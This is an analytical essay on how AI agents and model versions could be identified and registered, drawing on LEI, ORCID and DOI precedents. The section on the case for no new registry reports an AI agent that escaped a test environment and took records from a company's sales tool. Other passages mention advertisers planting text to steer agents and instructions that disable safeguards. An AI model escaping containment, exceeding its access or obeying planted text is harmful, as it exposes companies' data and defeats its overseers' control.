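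The European Union's database is still a plan. *Article 49 Registration* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers to register themselves and most kinds of high-risk system before putting the system on the market. Providers must also register any system that falls in a listed high-risk area but that they have judged not to be high-risk. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 amendments kept this second duty but reduced the information providers must supply. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission will control the database and the public will be able to read most of it.

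The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's main list, such as those that screen job applicants. Henning's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (2026), published by the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the database is also delayed until mid-to-late 2027. An agent that orders inner tubes is not on the list, so the bicycle company would have nothing to register even then.

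### Private proposals

AICID, the identifier scheme for AI scientists, copies ORCID's governance model. Vidal and Monperrus want a non-profit to keep the registry, settle disputes and enforce disclosure, so that no publisher, technology company or government can take control of it. Its board would include AI developers, publishers, universities and research-integrity bodies. Vidal and Monperrus also propose releasing the software and the full dataset, which would let a dissatisfied group set up a copy, much as ROR started from GRID. So far, an alpha version is online, but the non-profit does not exist.

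Two other schemes build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the network addresses of computers. An operator proves control of a domain name, and the agent's identity is tied to that name. The Agent Name Service (ANS), which originated at the domain seller GoDaddy, uses names like ans://v1.0.0.my-agent.example.com. The operator backs the name with certificates and an entry in a public log, so others can detect later changes. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* reports that an ANS record can include an LEI.

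ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, on 10 November 2026. Eleven organisations support it, and a technical steering committee controls the specification. The foundation calls the specification formalised, but Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article from a French news site written by AI agents, reports that all seven documents were still labelled as drafts nine days later. At least one other agent directory can already check ANS identities, so the scheme is in early use, but merchants are unlikely to see many customers' agents with an ANS identity.

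DNSid is much narrower. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes it as a single signed record that the owner publishes in the DNS. Identity Digital, which runs top-level domains, developed DNSid and turned the work into a separate company in September. In November, DNSid was still an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months unless renewed. Both schemes would give people a new reason to buy what their inventors sell. That is a reason to look closely at who sits on the committees, though it does not make the designs bad.

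Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a company directory that Microsoft began offering to business customers in 2025, at first as a preview. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a managed service in which an organisation controls its agents' access to its own systems from creation to retirement. If the bicycle company used such a directory, its manager could cut off a misbehaving agent's access in one place. But the customer and Microsoft control the directory, so on its own it does little for a merchant who wants an independent opinion of the agent.

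Singh and colleagues also describe NANDA, a research project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In NANDA, different parties can sign statements about an agent, called AgentFacts, so no single body has to vouch for everything. A shared index points to these statements. The survey rates this approach well, but several of its authors work at MIT, and others work at Cisco, which started another of the systems it compares. The survey reports that NANDA has worked with other agent protocols in company settings, which falls short of operating as a public service.

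*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing, is the most detailed proposal for a registry. Many issuers would compete to enrol agents, but all would write to one central list. Drake sorts identities into tiers by the quality of the proof. In the top two tiers, each identity needs a certified security chip or a physical token, which nobody can reuse for another identity, even after the first one retires. In the lowest tier, software alone is enough.

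A beta version is online, and Drake runs all of it: the issuer, the draft central registry, a draft governance website, and two services that accept the identifiers. The governing body does not exist yet. The test registry can create and check identities, but its command for moving an agent to another issuer does not work yet. Much of Drake's defence against a bad issuer depends on that command.

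| Scheme | Who would control identifiers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's filings | National and local internet regulators | Running |
| EU high-risk database | European Commission | Not open; expected mid-to-late 2027 |
| AICID | A non-profit with a mixed board | Alpha prototype |
| Agent Name Service | Owners of domain names, under a shared specification | Draft specification, early use |
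| DNSid | Owners of domain names | Internet-Draft |
| Entra Agent ID | Each customer organisation, through Microsoft | Offered since 2025 |
| NANDA | Many parties, with a shared index | Research project |
| Agent Identity Registry | Competing issuers with one central list | Beta run by its author |

### The argument for one global authority

The argument for a single authority needs four premises:

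1. A merchant who blocks an agent must be able to stop it from coming back under another identifier.
2. Only a registry that sees every registration can prevent this.
3. People can hold that registry to account, and replace it if it fails.
4. Governments, laboratories and operators will accept its authority.

Merchants who share complaints do need to keep a blocked agent out, though a payment provider checking a mandate does not.

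Drake argues for a single list because, if ten independent registries each accepted any certified chip once, someone with one laptop could register with all ten and appear to merchants as ten unrelated agents. With a single list, a second registration with the same chip would fail, so an operator who wanted a thousand identities would need about a thousand chips.

This works only where each identity is tied to something scarce. In the software-only tier, a program can keep generating new keys, and the central list will accept each one as a separate identity. Drake also admits that a dishonest issuer could invent nonexistent chips, which the list can't detect. The reasoning supports having one list, but not having only one issuer. The LEI system already checks each application against those pending at every other issuer, and its issuers still compete.

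On accountability, Drake proposes that the registry keep encrypted copies of its data, from which a successor could restore the service without changing any identifiers. No office would have the power to delete or reassign an identity. These are good precautions against a registry that stops working. Governance by members can also help an organisation survive the loss of a leader. When Jonathan Clark, who had managed the DOI Foundation since 2015, died suddenly in August 2026, the service continued under the foundation's board.

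A registry that works but serves the wrong people is hard to replace, because its managers have no reason to hand over the data and everyone who depends on it would have to move at once. Issuers have joined and left GLEIF's system, but nobody has had to replace GLEIF itself. Crossref suggests asking whether an organisation's elections have more candidates than seats, which is an easy and revealing test.

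I would expect the argument to fail on acceptance.

The G20 governments backed the LEI from the start, after a financial crisis that had alarmed them all. No comparable agreement exists for AI, and China and the European Union have each designed their own system. Even the research community, where the stakes were low and most of the parties knew each other, did not accept ISNI as its only identifier.

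### The argument for many issuers

A federation, in which many issuers work under shared rules, has practical advantages. A Croatian agency can read the Croatian business register and deal with applicants in Croatian. If one issuer fails, others can take over its customers, as happened in Zagreb. An applicant whom one issuer treats badly can also go to another.

The usual objection to a federation is that it is only as careful as its most careless issuer. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created a false certificate for Google that was used to spy on people in Iran. Most browsers accepted it because they accepted everything DigiNotar signed. Google's browser, Chrome, had a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google's sites, so it warned its users, and those warnings exposed the attack. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their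 lists of trusted issuers and it went bankrupt within weeks, but this severe penalty came only after people had been spied on.

Drake proposes letting each merchant decide whether to trust what an issuer signs, based on the issuer's audits, its history and the country whose courts it answers to. A large payment provider could do this well. A parts merchant would probably accept whatever its software accepted by default, so whoever wrote that software would be deciding for thousands of shops.

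The number of issuers matters less than how much they share. The DOI agencies share an identifier format and a lookup, but one article can still receive two DOIs. The LEI issuers also share a record format and a duplicate check, and their customers can switch issuers. A federation of issuers for AI agents would need all of these features. Without a common duplicate check, an operator blocked by one issuer could try another.

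### The argument for no new registry

Some designs have no issuer. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, a company needs no one's approval to publish a description of its agent, called an Agent Card, at a standard address on its own website. According to Singh and colleagues, the card includes the agent's skills and the kinds of login it accepts. A merchant who already trusts the bicycle company's website can read the card there, and no central body learns that the merchant looked.

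Issuing identifiers without a central body also avoids some of the dangers of having one. *Why AI agents need trusted identity infrastructure*, by the industry association Digital Identity NZ, warns that a few companies with private registries could lock customers in and escape scrutiny. It prefers ANS because the DNS already exists and no single AI company owns it. It also asks who would govern the identities of agents that act for New Zealanders, including how Māori claims over data would apply. This is a fair question, because small countries rarely get to write the rules of a global registry.

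But the DNS is itself a registry. It has a single root and a global coordinating body, and companies such as GoDaddy sell the names. Domain registrations also expire. If the bicycle company forgets to renew its domain, a stranger can buy it and publish an agent under the old name. This risk is Drake's main reason for rejecting domain names as lasting identifiers. An operator with a bad reputation can also escape it by buying a new domain in a few minutes.

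According to CircleID, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment took a large batch of records on 30 October 2026 from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a maker of login software. WorkOS could not find the agent's owner, and learned who it was only because the researcher read the company's first public notice and wrote in.

CircleID presents this as the gap that ANS and DNSid aim to fill. They might have helped, but only if the researcher had given the agent an identity and the agent had presented it while taking the records. People who test agents in a sealed environment have little reason to register them, because they do not expect the agents to get out. A registry would have had the same problem. Either approach could have helped WorkOS only if it had refused every agent without an identifier, and even then an intruder might have used a route where identifiers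 were not checked.

### A rival state

Suppose the authority is headquartered in the United States, and the US government orders it to stop serving Chinese companies. Drake's draft concedes that a rule against deleting identities does not protect them from courts, sanctions or the seizure of equipment. An order could force the system to drop an issuer, and every agent it served would then need a new issuer. If the order covered all issuers, the agents would keep their identifiers, but nobody could lawfully sign credentials for them.

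Crossref, which registers identifiers for research, is a New York corporation with members in 167 countries. It is setting up a related association in Belgium so that no one country's politics can shut it down. A legal entity in a second country helps if one government turns hostile, but less if two governments make conflicting demands.

Even without a dispute, a country's formal membership of a global system may not keep its records up to date. Chinese entities hold about 101,000 active LEIs, but GLEIF puts the country's non-renewal rate at 97.8 per cent, so almost nobody is confirming that the records are still correct. Russia's rate is 71.4 per cent. Politics need not be the cause, since Belize's rate is 79.6 per cent.

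A federation works better here, because each state can have an issuer it trusts and foreign merchants can decide whether to accept that issuer. However, a government could use its issuer to register companies and agents that don't exist. Other members could drop the issuer, but that would also cut off its honest customers. With domain names alone, a state can block foreign names on its own networks, but taking a name away from an operator abroad is harder.

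States will run their own registries regardless of what others build, and companies that want to sell in those states will comply. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple had completed a Chinese filing to cover Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops. An international record could include the Chinese filing number, as ROR's records include the ISNI. This would require far less agreement between governments than a common authority would.

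### A dominant laboratory

The laboratory behind the purchasing agent would be a convenient issuer because it knows which weights are running, can attach an identifier to every session, and can cut off an agent that misbehaves. Much of Chan and colleagues' design relies on such companies. If one laboratory served most of the world's agents, merchants might accept only its identifiers.

If laboratories issued the identifiers, the bicycle company's agent would lose its identifier when the company moved to a rival laboratory in June. The agent would also lose the reputation it had earned with merchants. A laboratory could keep customers this way even if its identifiers were free. It would also be the first to receive complaints about its own models, including the April update.

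A global authority would not remove this risk, because a dominant laboratory might supply much of the authority's money and expertise and expect influence in return. AICID's mixed board would dilute that influence, as long as the developers could not outvote the other members. Drake goes further by keeping the issuer's name out of the identifier, so that an agent can change issuers and keep its history. ISNI offers a precedent, because even a platform as large as YouTube cannot withdraw an ISNI it requested, so a musician who leaves YouTube keeps the number.

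Domain names do well on this test. If an agent's name is under the bicycle company's own domain, the company can switch the agent to another laboratory's model and keep the name. Identifying model versions, though, requires the laboratory's involvement, because nobody else knows when the weights have changed. It makes sense for laboratories to issue identifiers for their models and for someone else to issue identifiers for the agents that customers build on them.

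### A hobbyist with open weights

Suppose a retired mechanic downloads a model with public weights and runs it at home as an agent that searches for parts for old racing bicycles. There is no laboratory to issue an identifier and no company to hold an LEI. Anyone can identify the model by computing the hash of its weights file, but the agent is harder to identify.

Drake's system would accept the mechanic. Basic enrolment is free, a home computer with a suitable security chip could qualify for the top tier, and anyone else can use the software-only tier. Merchants would see the tier and could set their limits accordingly. Most systems built for companies would not accommodate individuals this way. In a federation of commercial issuers, private individuals would depend on at least one issuer wanting customers who spend almost nothing, so a rule that at least one must serve them may be necessary.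 AICID requires only a linked ORCID iD, but it is for AI scientists.

A domain name would also work if the mechanic is willing to buy one and keep it. Some hobbyists will do none of these things, either on principle or because they don't know about them. Neither a global authority nor a federation can stop someone from running a model on a home computer, and state filing rules for public services will mostly not cover private use.

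If merchants refused all unregistered agents, the issuers of identifiers would in effect decide who could use an agent to shop. A parts merchant can instead ask a mechanic's unregistered agent to pay in advance, and offer credit and bulk orders only to agents whose operators it can find.

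## What the record says and who may read it

To find an agent's operator, a merchant looks up the agent's identifier and reads the record. A digital signature can prove who wrote that record, but the writer may still have lied or, as Chan and colleagues point out, made a mistake.

When the bicycle company types its own address into the record, it declares a fact. If the registry's staff then find the same address in an independent authoritative source, such as the business register, they have corroborated it. A third party can also assert a fact, as when an auditor adds a test result to a model's record. Readers need to know who supplied each fact, because a declared fact may well be true and a third party may be careless.

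### Who added each line of an ORCID record

Researchers can enter their own jobs, degrees and publications in their ORCID records. If the researcher allows it, ORCID's member organisations can add items too, such as a job added by a university or an article added by a publisher. The record shows the source of each item, and ORCID (2022) calls items that members add "Trust Markers". According to ORCID, publishers have supplied the most Trust Markers.

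Very few jobs listed in ORCID have a Trust Marker. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted 12,899,568 affiliations in ORCID's public data file for 2024. Researchers had entered 12,583,409 of them, institutions 316,085 and other third parties 74, so institutions had vouched for about 2.5 per cent. SCImago Lab found proportionally more Trust Markers at higher-ranked institutions, but the correlation is weak (−0.23), and richer universities may simply have more staff to connect their personnel systems to ORCID. Because the markers are so rare, a missing one is almost no evidence that a researcher has invented a job.

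A marker can also be weaker than it looks. ORCID's green tick, for example, depends on who added the item to the record. DataCite's *Why don’t my works have a trust marker in ORCID* explains that the same article gets a tick if DataCite adds it automatically, but not if the researcher finds its DOI with a search tool and adds it by hand.

The automatic route relies on the iDs in the DOI's own record, which someone may have typed in. Baglioni and colleagues found that Zenodo, which gets its DOIs from DataCite, let uploaders enter their co-authors' iDs without any check. A mistyped iD could put an article on a stranger's record, with a green tick, if the stranger had switched on automatic updates. Haak, Demeranville and Peters (2018) argue in *ORCID Assertion Assurance Pathways* that a reader who sees a named source needs to know whether it is responsible for the information or only passing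 it on. An AI registry will have the same problem when a hosting platform fills in a model's record from whatever the uploader wrote.

### Corroboration in the LEI system

Applicants for an LEI declare their name, address and other basic facts, and the issuer checks these against public sources. GLEIF describes a record as "fully corroborated" if authoritative public sources are enough to confirm what the applicant supplied. Otherwise the record is "entity-supplied only". Many funds and trusts have records of this second kind because they don't have to file with a local register, so an uncorroborated record is not necessarily suspicious.

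In the second quarter of 2026, 87.9 per cent of LEI records were fully corroborated, compared with ORCID's 2.5 per cent. The LEI issuers had an easier job because governments already keep registers of companies, while there is no official register of researchers. AI registries can also check operators against official registers, but no government office can confirm almost anything else in their records, such as which model an agent used on a given day.

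Corroboration also can't make a record more accurate than the source behind it. Britain's Companies House largely had to accept what companies filed until a 2023 law gave it stronger powers. An LEI issuer could compare a false address with the same false address in the register and find a match.

### A complete field that reveals little

Since 2017 the LEI system has also asked companies who owns them. By the end of June 2026, 99 per cent of registrants had reported on their direct and ultimate parents. The answers about direct parents are less impressive than the response rate:

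| Answer | Share of registrants |
|---|---|
| A direct parent that has an LEI | 4% |
| A direct parent that has no LEI | 4% |
| No direct parent under the definition used | 89% |
| Not public | 3% |

Most of the 89 per cent are probably telling the truth. The definition comes from accounting, where a parent is a company that combines a subsidiary's accounts with its own. The bicycle company therefore has no parent if two sisters own it, and neither do ten shell companies that one man owns in his own name.

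Even when a record names a parent, the registrant may be the only source for the link. GLEIF reports that 51.2 per cent of links to direct parents that have an LEI are fully corroborated, 6.2 per cent are partially corroborated and 42.6 per cent are entity-supplied only. Only about one registrant in fifty therefore has a fully corroborated link to such a parent.

Suppose one of the ten shell companies runs an agent that orders bicycle parts on credit and never pays. The merchant follows the agent's record to the company's LEI and finds a corroborated name and address but no parent company. Every entry is correct, yet the merchant still can't tell who controls the company, or that the same man's other agents have cheated nine other merchants.

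Finding him requires a different kind of register, which lists a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Many countries have one, but access is sensitive. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened member states' registers to the general public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy.

An AI registry should record the operator's number in the national business register rather than collect ownership data again. An investigator with the right to see that data would then know exactly which company to look up. The registry's success should be measured by how often an investigator who starts from an agent's identifier reaches a person who controls the operator, rather than by how many fields operators have filled in.

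### Empty profiles and false ones

ORCID has the opposite problem. Most of its records have historically contained very little. *Reflections on the Misuses of ORCID iDs* (Baglioni, Mannocci and colleagues, 2021) reports that 73.5 per cent of the 10,324,141 profiles in October 2020 listed no research outputs. Records may have become more complete since then, at least in some countries. ORCID reports that Australian researchers' records are on average 55 per cent complete, the second-highest figure among countries with more than 50,000 researchers.

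An empty profile may still be genuine. Some people register because a journal's form requires it and never come back. The 2021 paper gives the example of a published author whose profile had no curated list of works. Other people hide their works from the public, as ORCID allows. But a spammer's profile can look much the same to outsiders. Baglioni and colleagues could not estimate how many profiles were fake because their method relied on publications.

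ORCID could check people more strictly when they register. Baglioni and colleagues compare it with Britain's driver licensing agency, which checks both who applicants are and whether they are entitled to a licence. ORCID chose open registration, partly so that independent and early-career researchers could join. Their 2021 paper proposed registering people only through their institutions, with colleagues endorsing anyone without an institution. That would keep out most spammers, but researchers who changed jobs would need a way to take their iD with them.

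Paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated papers, exploit the openness more deliberately. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) reports that they misuse existing iDs or register new ones for each paper. The study still recommends that journals require iDs from all authors, because a group of co-authors with new iDs and little history is a warning sign.

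The registration date is useful because the registrant doesn't supply it. A paper mill can invent a professor's career in an afternoon, but it can't backdate the iD's registration. To get an old iD, it has to register one and wait, or buy one that is already old, and both are harder than entering false details. An agent registry would get the same benefit by publishing the date it issued each identifier.

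### Rachel So

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026), in *Project Rachel*, describe a more unusual false scholarly profile. They created an AI author called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and had software write papers about AI in academic publishing. Journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar, which searches the web for academic papers, found them, and Rachel So soon had a profile there like any other author's.

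The first paper appeared on 11 March 2025. On 16 August the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, and the researchers declined. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden became the first known work to cite one of the papers. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another of the papers as its top source on journals' policies for AI-generated content.

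One invitation and a student's citation amount to little academic recognition. The researchers never asked the editor or the student what they had known, though they think the student probably didn't realise an AI had written the paper. But the case shows how a disclosure can be missed. Every paper stated that Rachel So was "an AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile gave casual visitors no sign of this, so an editor searching for experts by profile alone would not have seen it.

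Most of the papers also have DOIs, which still work because a DOI identifies a paper regardless of who or what wrote it. Monperrus and colleagues propose a separate field for whether an author is human. They would reserve ORCID iDs for people, with stricter checks, and give AI systems an "AI Author ID". This information belongs in the author's record because databases copy records from one another much more reliably than they copy a sentence at the end of a PDF.

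### A minimum record for a model version

Each extra field takes work to keep correct and is another place where readers may find an error. A minimum record should therefore contain only facts that a relying party would act on. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three things for an AI identifier: a system card, a database of incidents, and links to the instances this one came from and those it created. Their list is for a running instance, so a model version needs a somewhat different one.

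| Field | Who supplies it | Who could corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier and registration date | Laboratory; the registry adds the date | The registry's log |
| Company responsible | Laboratory | An LEI issuer or business register |
| Hash of the weights | Laboratory | Anyone with the file; for secret weights, an auditor with access |
| Parent versions and type of change | Whoever made the change | Anyone who can compare the weights |
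| System card for this exact version | Laboratory | Outside testers, who can repeat some of the tests |
| Test certificates | Auditors | Other auditors |
| Incidents | Customers and other affected people | The laboratory or an investigator |

Outsiders can check nearly all of this when a model's weights are public. When the weights are secret, checking several of the fields depends on the laboratory's cooperation, and the registry should mark those fields as declared rather than verified until an auditor has seen the evidence.

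Existing model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on sites such as Hugging Face, contain much of this information and other details, such as advice on what a model is for, but the writer of each card decides what to include. Pautsch and colleagues note that some cards name the original model, the training data or the software a model needs, but that Hugging Face neither requires these links nor puts them in a standard form. A program checking ten thousand cards for descendants of a faulty model will therefore miss many of them, even though a person reading one card may find that a model is a compressed copy of another.

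Better documentation can benefit its writer. Pautsch and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between the popularity of models on Hugging Face and the quality of their documentation. The direction of causation is uncertain, because popular models may also attract people willing to document them. A well-written card can still be out of date, so the minimum record ties the system card to one version.

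### A minimum record for an agent

An agent's record has to help a merchant decide whether to accept an order, and help an investigator afterwards.

| Field | Who supplies it | Who could corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier and registration date | Registry | Anyone who can read its log |
| Operator and its registration number | Operator | A business register; for a private person, an identity check |
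| Contact who can stop the agent | Operator | The registry, by sending a test message |
| Hosted service and model version, with dates | Operator's software | The laboratory, from its own logs |
| Permissions and spending limit | Operator | The payment provider, for spending |
| Agents from which it was copied or that it replaced | Operator | The registry, in part, from shared keys or payment accounts |
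| Complaints and their outcomes | Merchants and other affected people | The registry or an investigator |

The contact is the easiest field to test and perhaps the most useful in an emergency. A registry could message the bicycle company on a random Saturday night and publish how long the company took to answer. The model version is harder to check, because only the laboratory knows which weights it was running.

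Agent descriptions already exist, but they serve another purpose. An A2A Agent Card is for customers who want to send the agent work. When an agent comes to a parts merchant to buy something, the merchant cares less about the agent's skills than about who will pay, which the card's list of skills doesn't show.

Pautsch and colleagues propose a fuller description, called a manifest, that software can read. It would have to list what the agent can do, what kinds of input and output it handles, which protocols it uses, what permissions it needs and which other components it depends on. They compare the permissions to those of an Android app, which the phone's operating system checks when the app is installed and used. This check is stronger than corroboration because the phone can stop an app from going beyond what it declared. A payment provider can likewise enforce an agent's spending limit.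 Nobody can enforce a declaration that an agent will visit only bicycle merchants unless the company blocks every other site.

Pautsch and colleagues also want the manifest to come with evidence of checks. They borrow the method from software supply chains, where a checker publishes a signed summary of the checks it has made. With such a summary on an agent's record, the merchant would see that a named auditor had tested for planted instructions in February, and would no longer have the operator as its only source.

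Complaints need different rules from the items in ORCID. ORCID's members may add an item only with the researcher's permission, which works because the items are things like jobs and prizes. No operator would permit a complaint such as "ordered forty boxes and refused to pay". For complaints to be useful, merchants must be able to add them without the operator's consent, and the operator must be able to reply and have false ones removed.

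The registry also has to decide what a complaint is about. Chan and colleagues point out that an incident can belong to one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions. If only the bicycle company's agent misreads pack sizes, the complaint belongs on that agent's record. If two hundred companies' agents start misreading them in the same week of April, the laboratory's new version is the more likely cause. The incident should then be listed on that version's record, so that merchants can watch for other agents that use it.

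The record should leave out the agent's instructions and stored notes. Chan and colleagues observe that instructions can contain private information as well as things a merchant would want to know, such as text that disables the model's safeguards. An inspector could read the instructions and publish only whether they contain such text. The record should also leave out details about the user. A merchant could use them to score customers, which Chan and colleagues warn could unfairly exclude some groups, much as software for detecting abusive language has wrongly flagged African American English.

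### What a stable identifier gives away

The LEI system publishes nearly everything, which suits companies. ORCID serves individual people, so it lets researchers set the visibility of each item, but hiding items makes a record less useful to anyone who relies on it. Baglioni and colleagues note that an editor can have trouble confirming that an iD belongs to an author who has made most of the record private. Some agents work for companies and others for private individuals, so a registry of agents will have to accommodate both.

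A woman's agent might renew her prescriptions, look for a flat and give money to a political party. If it presents the same identifier each time, the pharmacy, the letting agency and the party can compare their logs and find that they are dealing with the same person, even without her name. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people across websites. An agent might reveal more than a browser does, since it could handle most of its owner's affairs for years.

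A company that recognises an agent can also try to influence it. Chan and colleagues suggest that advertisers might feed it text designed to make it recommend their products, and that political campaigns or governments could do something similar. They add that incident reports with times and details may help outsiders identify the user, and that the database linking identifiers to user accounts would attract hackers and overreaching governments.

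Each of the three common replies to this objection must still let an investigator find out who was responsible, connect incidents at different merchants and establish what software was running.

### Showing only part of the record

With selective disclosure, the agent proves some facts to a merchant and keeps the rest hidden. Suppose an issuer has checked the operator's name, home town and spending limit. For each fact, the issuer's software picks a long random number and computes a hash of the fact and the number together. It signs the list of hashes and gives it to the agent, along with the facts and the random numbers. To prove its spending limit, the agent sends a merchant the signed list, the limit and the limit's random number. The merchant's software computes the hash again and finds it on the list. The merchant learns nothing from the other hashes because it doesn't have their random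 numbers. If the issuer had hashed the town alone, the merchant could discover it by hashing the name of every town in the country until one matched.

If an agent shows every merchant the same signed list, two merchants can compare copies and tell that they dealt with the same agent, even if it revealed different facts to each. The issuer can prevent this by providing a separate list for each merchant, with new random numbers and a new key. More advanced signatures can do the same with a single credential.

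Facts that are harmless on their own can also identify an agent when combined. Among ten million agents, one in a hundred might use a certain model version, one in a hundred might have an operator in a certain town, and one in a thousand might have been registered on a certain date. If these facts are independent, on average only one agent will fit all three. A short record therefore protects privacy as well as saving work, and the record for a private person's agent should give the year of registration rather than the day.

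Selective disclosure can leave investigators without the name they need. If the agent proves only that a registered company is behind it, the merchant with the forty boxes doesn't know whom to bill. Someone has to keep the name and be willing to release it, perhaps only under a court order. Chan and colleagues think information that identifies users may be suitable only for government authorities, but they acknowledge that anyone who obtains it can pass it on.

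### A different identifier for each service

The issuer can also give an agent a different identifier for each service it uses, by hashing the service's name together with the agent's secret number. Each service always sees the same string for that agent, so it can block the agent or reward it for paying promptly, but two services see unrelated strings and can't tell that they have a customer in common.

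The merchants also can't warn each other directly. When the purchasing agent gets stuck in its Saturday-night loop, the first merchant can only report its own string to the issuer. The issuer then has to recognise the agent and tell the other merchants which of their strings to block. This works if the issuer is available at the weekend. The arrangement could work rather well for police investigating scam calls made through several telephone companies, because one request to the issuer would connect all the strings.

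This makes the issuer powerful. It has to hold the secret number, because an operator that held it could change it and return to every merchant as a stranger. In the simplest design, the issuer then learns which services each agent visits. It can therefore see the habits that the woman with the prescriptions has hidden from the pharmacy and the letting agency.

Separate identifiers also don't help much when something has to be delivered to her home, because the pharmacy and a bookshop both need her address and can match their records on it. They offer more protection when an agent is only looking for information, for instance comparing insurance quotes or reading about an illness.

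### Identifying only the operator

A registry could identify operators and leave their agents without identifiers. The bicycle company would lose no personal privacy, since its name and address are already public. Investigators would reach the responsible party in one step, whichever sub-agent made the scam call.

They would learn much less about what went wrong. The company has two shops and two agents, and only its own logs would show which agent ordered the forty boxes and which model version it was using. If a company expects to pay for a mistake, it has a reason to get rid of those logs.

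The tracking problem is worst for private individuals, such as a self-employed plumber, because the operator's identifier is the person's own and every site would see the same one. Larger operators provide more protection. The identifier of a company of five thousand people reveals little about the employee who sent an agent to look something up.

How an agent should be identified, and who may read its record, depends on whose agent it is. A company's agent can have a public record and one stable identifier, because merchants need to share complaints about it and the company already gave up its anonymity by registering. An individual's agent should have a different identifier for each service, and the issuer should be able to link those identifiers when a court requires it. In both cases the model version's record can be public, since millions of people may use the same version, although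 someone who runs a rare home-made version may prefer not to reveal which one it is.

The issuer would still have to decide how long to keep the links between one person's identifiers. Chan and colleagues do not specify a period, but mention that financial institutions must keep records for set times. Deleting the links after a week would protect the woman's privacy well, but the issuer could not then use them to help a merchant who discovered a fraud a month later. Buyers can often dispute a card payment for about four months, so the issuer could keep the links for that long, and longer only if someone had complained.

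## Keeping identifiers working after things change or end

An issuer that promises to keep an agent's identifier working, whether for four months or forty years, could mean that the string will never be assigned to anything else, that looking it up will work, that someone will keep the record up to date, or that the agent itself will still exist. People call all of these persistence, and a registry can provide some of them without the others.

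When a telephone company gives an old number to a new customer, the lookup works and the record is current, but the new customer gets calls from the previous owner's friends. The LEI system, by contrast, still lets anyone look up the LEI of a company that no longer operates. Andrew Treloar's list in Crossref's *January 2015 DOI Outage* (2015) has five kinds of persistence because it separates the stored address from the means of changing it. If nobody can change the address, the link works only until the thing it points to moves.

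### A forgotten renewal

On the morning of 20 January 2015, the domain name doi.org expired. The Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI), an American non-profit, managed the domain and ran the lookup service for the DOI Foundation. In a statement that day, CNRI admitted it had missed a reminder email earlier that month (Crossref, *Problems with dx.doi.org on January 20th 2015*, 2015). It renewed the domain shortly after 9 a.m., but at times over the next 48 hours, up to half of all DOI lookups failed. The internet's name servers keep copies of one another's entries, and some were still deleting doi.org while others were adding it back.

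Every DOI, stored address and article was still there. Readers could have reached any article by replacing "dx.doi.org" in its link with "dx.crossref.org" or "hdl.handle.net", which led to the same service, but hardly anyone knew this. Crossref's software used these other names, so its staff heard about the failure from people on Twitter, who mostly blamed Crossref.

The domain's seller, GoDaddy, allowed a grace period for late renewals. Without one, a stranger could have bought doi.org within minutes and redirected every DOI link to any site they chose. CNRI has since set the domain to renew automatically. Crossref's board also asked its staff to explore what it would take to stop depending on CNRI and the DOI Foundation.

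Eleven years later, Crossref still depended on both. Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* (2026) describes a surge of traffic that overwhelmed several of CNRI's servers at about 06:30 UTC. Crossref DOIs stopped resolving, and publishers could not register new ones. CNRI restored the lookup service by 09:30, but Crossref's system kept login sessions that no longer worked, so registration did not return to normal until 10:18.

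A three-hour outage is a nuisance for readers following footnote links, but a payment provider that looks up every agent before releasing money would have to stop all purchases or let them through unchecked, unless it had a downloaded copy of the registry to use instead. That copy might lack the morning's changes. Agents should also present the bare identifier and not only a web address containing it, so that another server can look it up if the usual domain fails.

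### DOIs that work in a browser

A lookup can also fail after the DOI server correctly redirects the reader, because the publisher's website often forwards the reader again. Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, tested 10,000 randomly selected DOIs with four kinds of request. They sent each request from a rented computer outside their laboratory, Los Alamos, and again from the laboratory's network, which has subscriptions to some of the journals. For comparison, they also tested 10,000 popular web addresses.

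| Successful responses | DOIs, outside network | DOIs, laboratory network | Popular web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the page's headers only | 75.4% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Plain request for the page | 53.1% | 76.1% | 56.7% |
| Request that imitates a browser's settings | 70.7% | 80.3% | 57.4% |
| Request through the Chrome browser | 87.8% | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| All four requests successful | 48.3% | 66.9% | 53.6% |

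In Klein and Balakireva's study, about 72 per cent of individual requests from the outside network succeeded. They conclude that more than half failed, but their figure of 51.7 per cent is the share of DOIs for which at least one of the four requests failed.

The results are also weak evidence about how long DOIs last. Popular websites did only slightly better than DOIs on the outside network, and worse than DOIs on the laboratory network. Publishers often block software they suspect of copying their articles in bulk, and a blocked request looks like a failure even if the article is where the DOI leads. Measuring persistence would require testing the same DOIs again years later.

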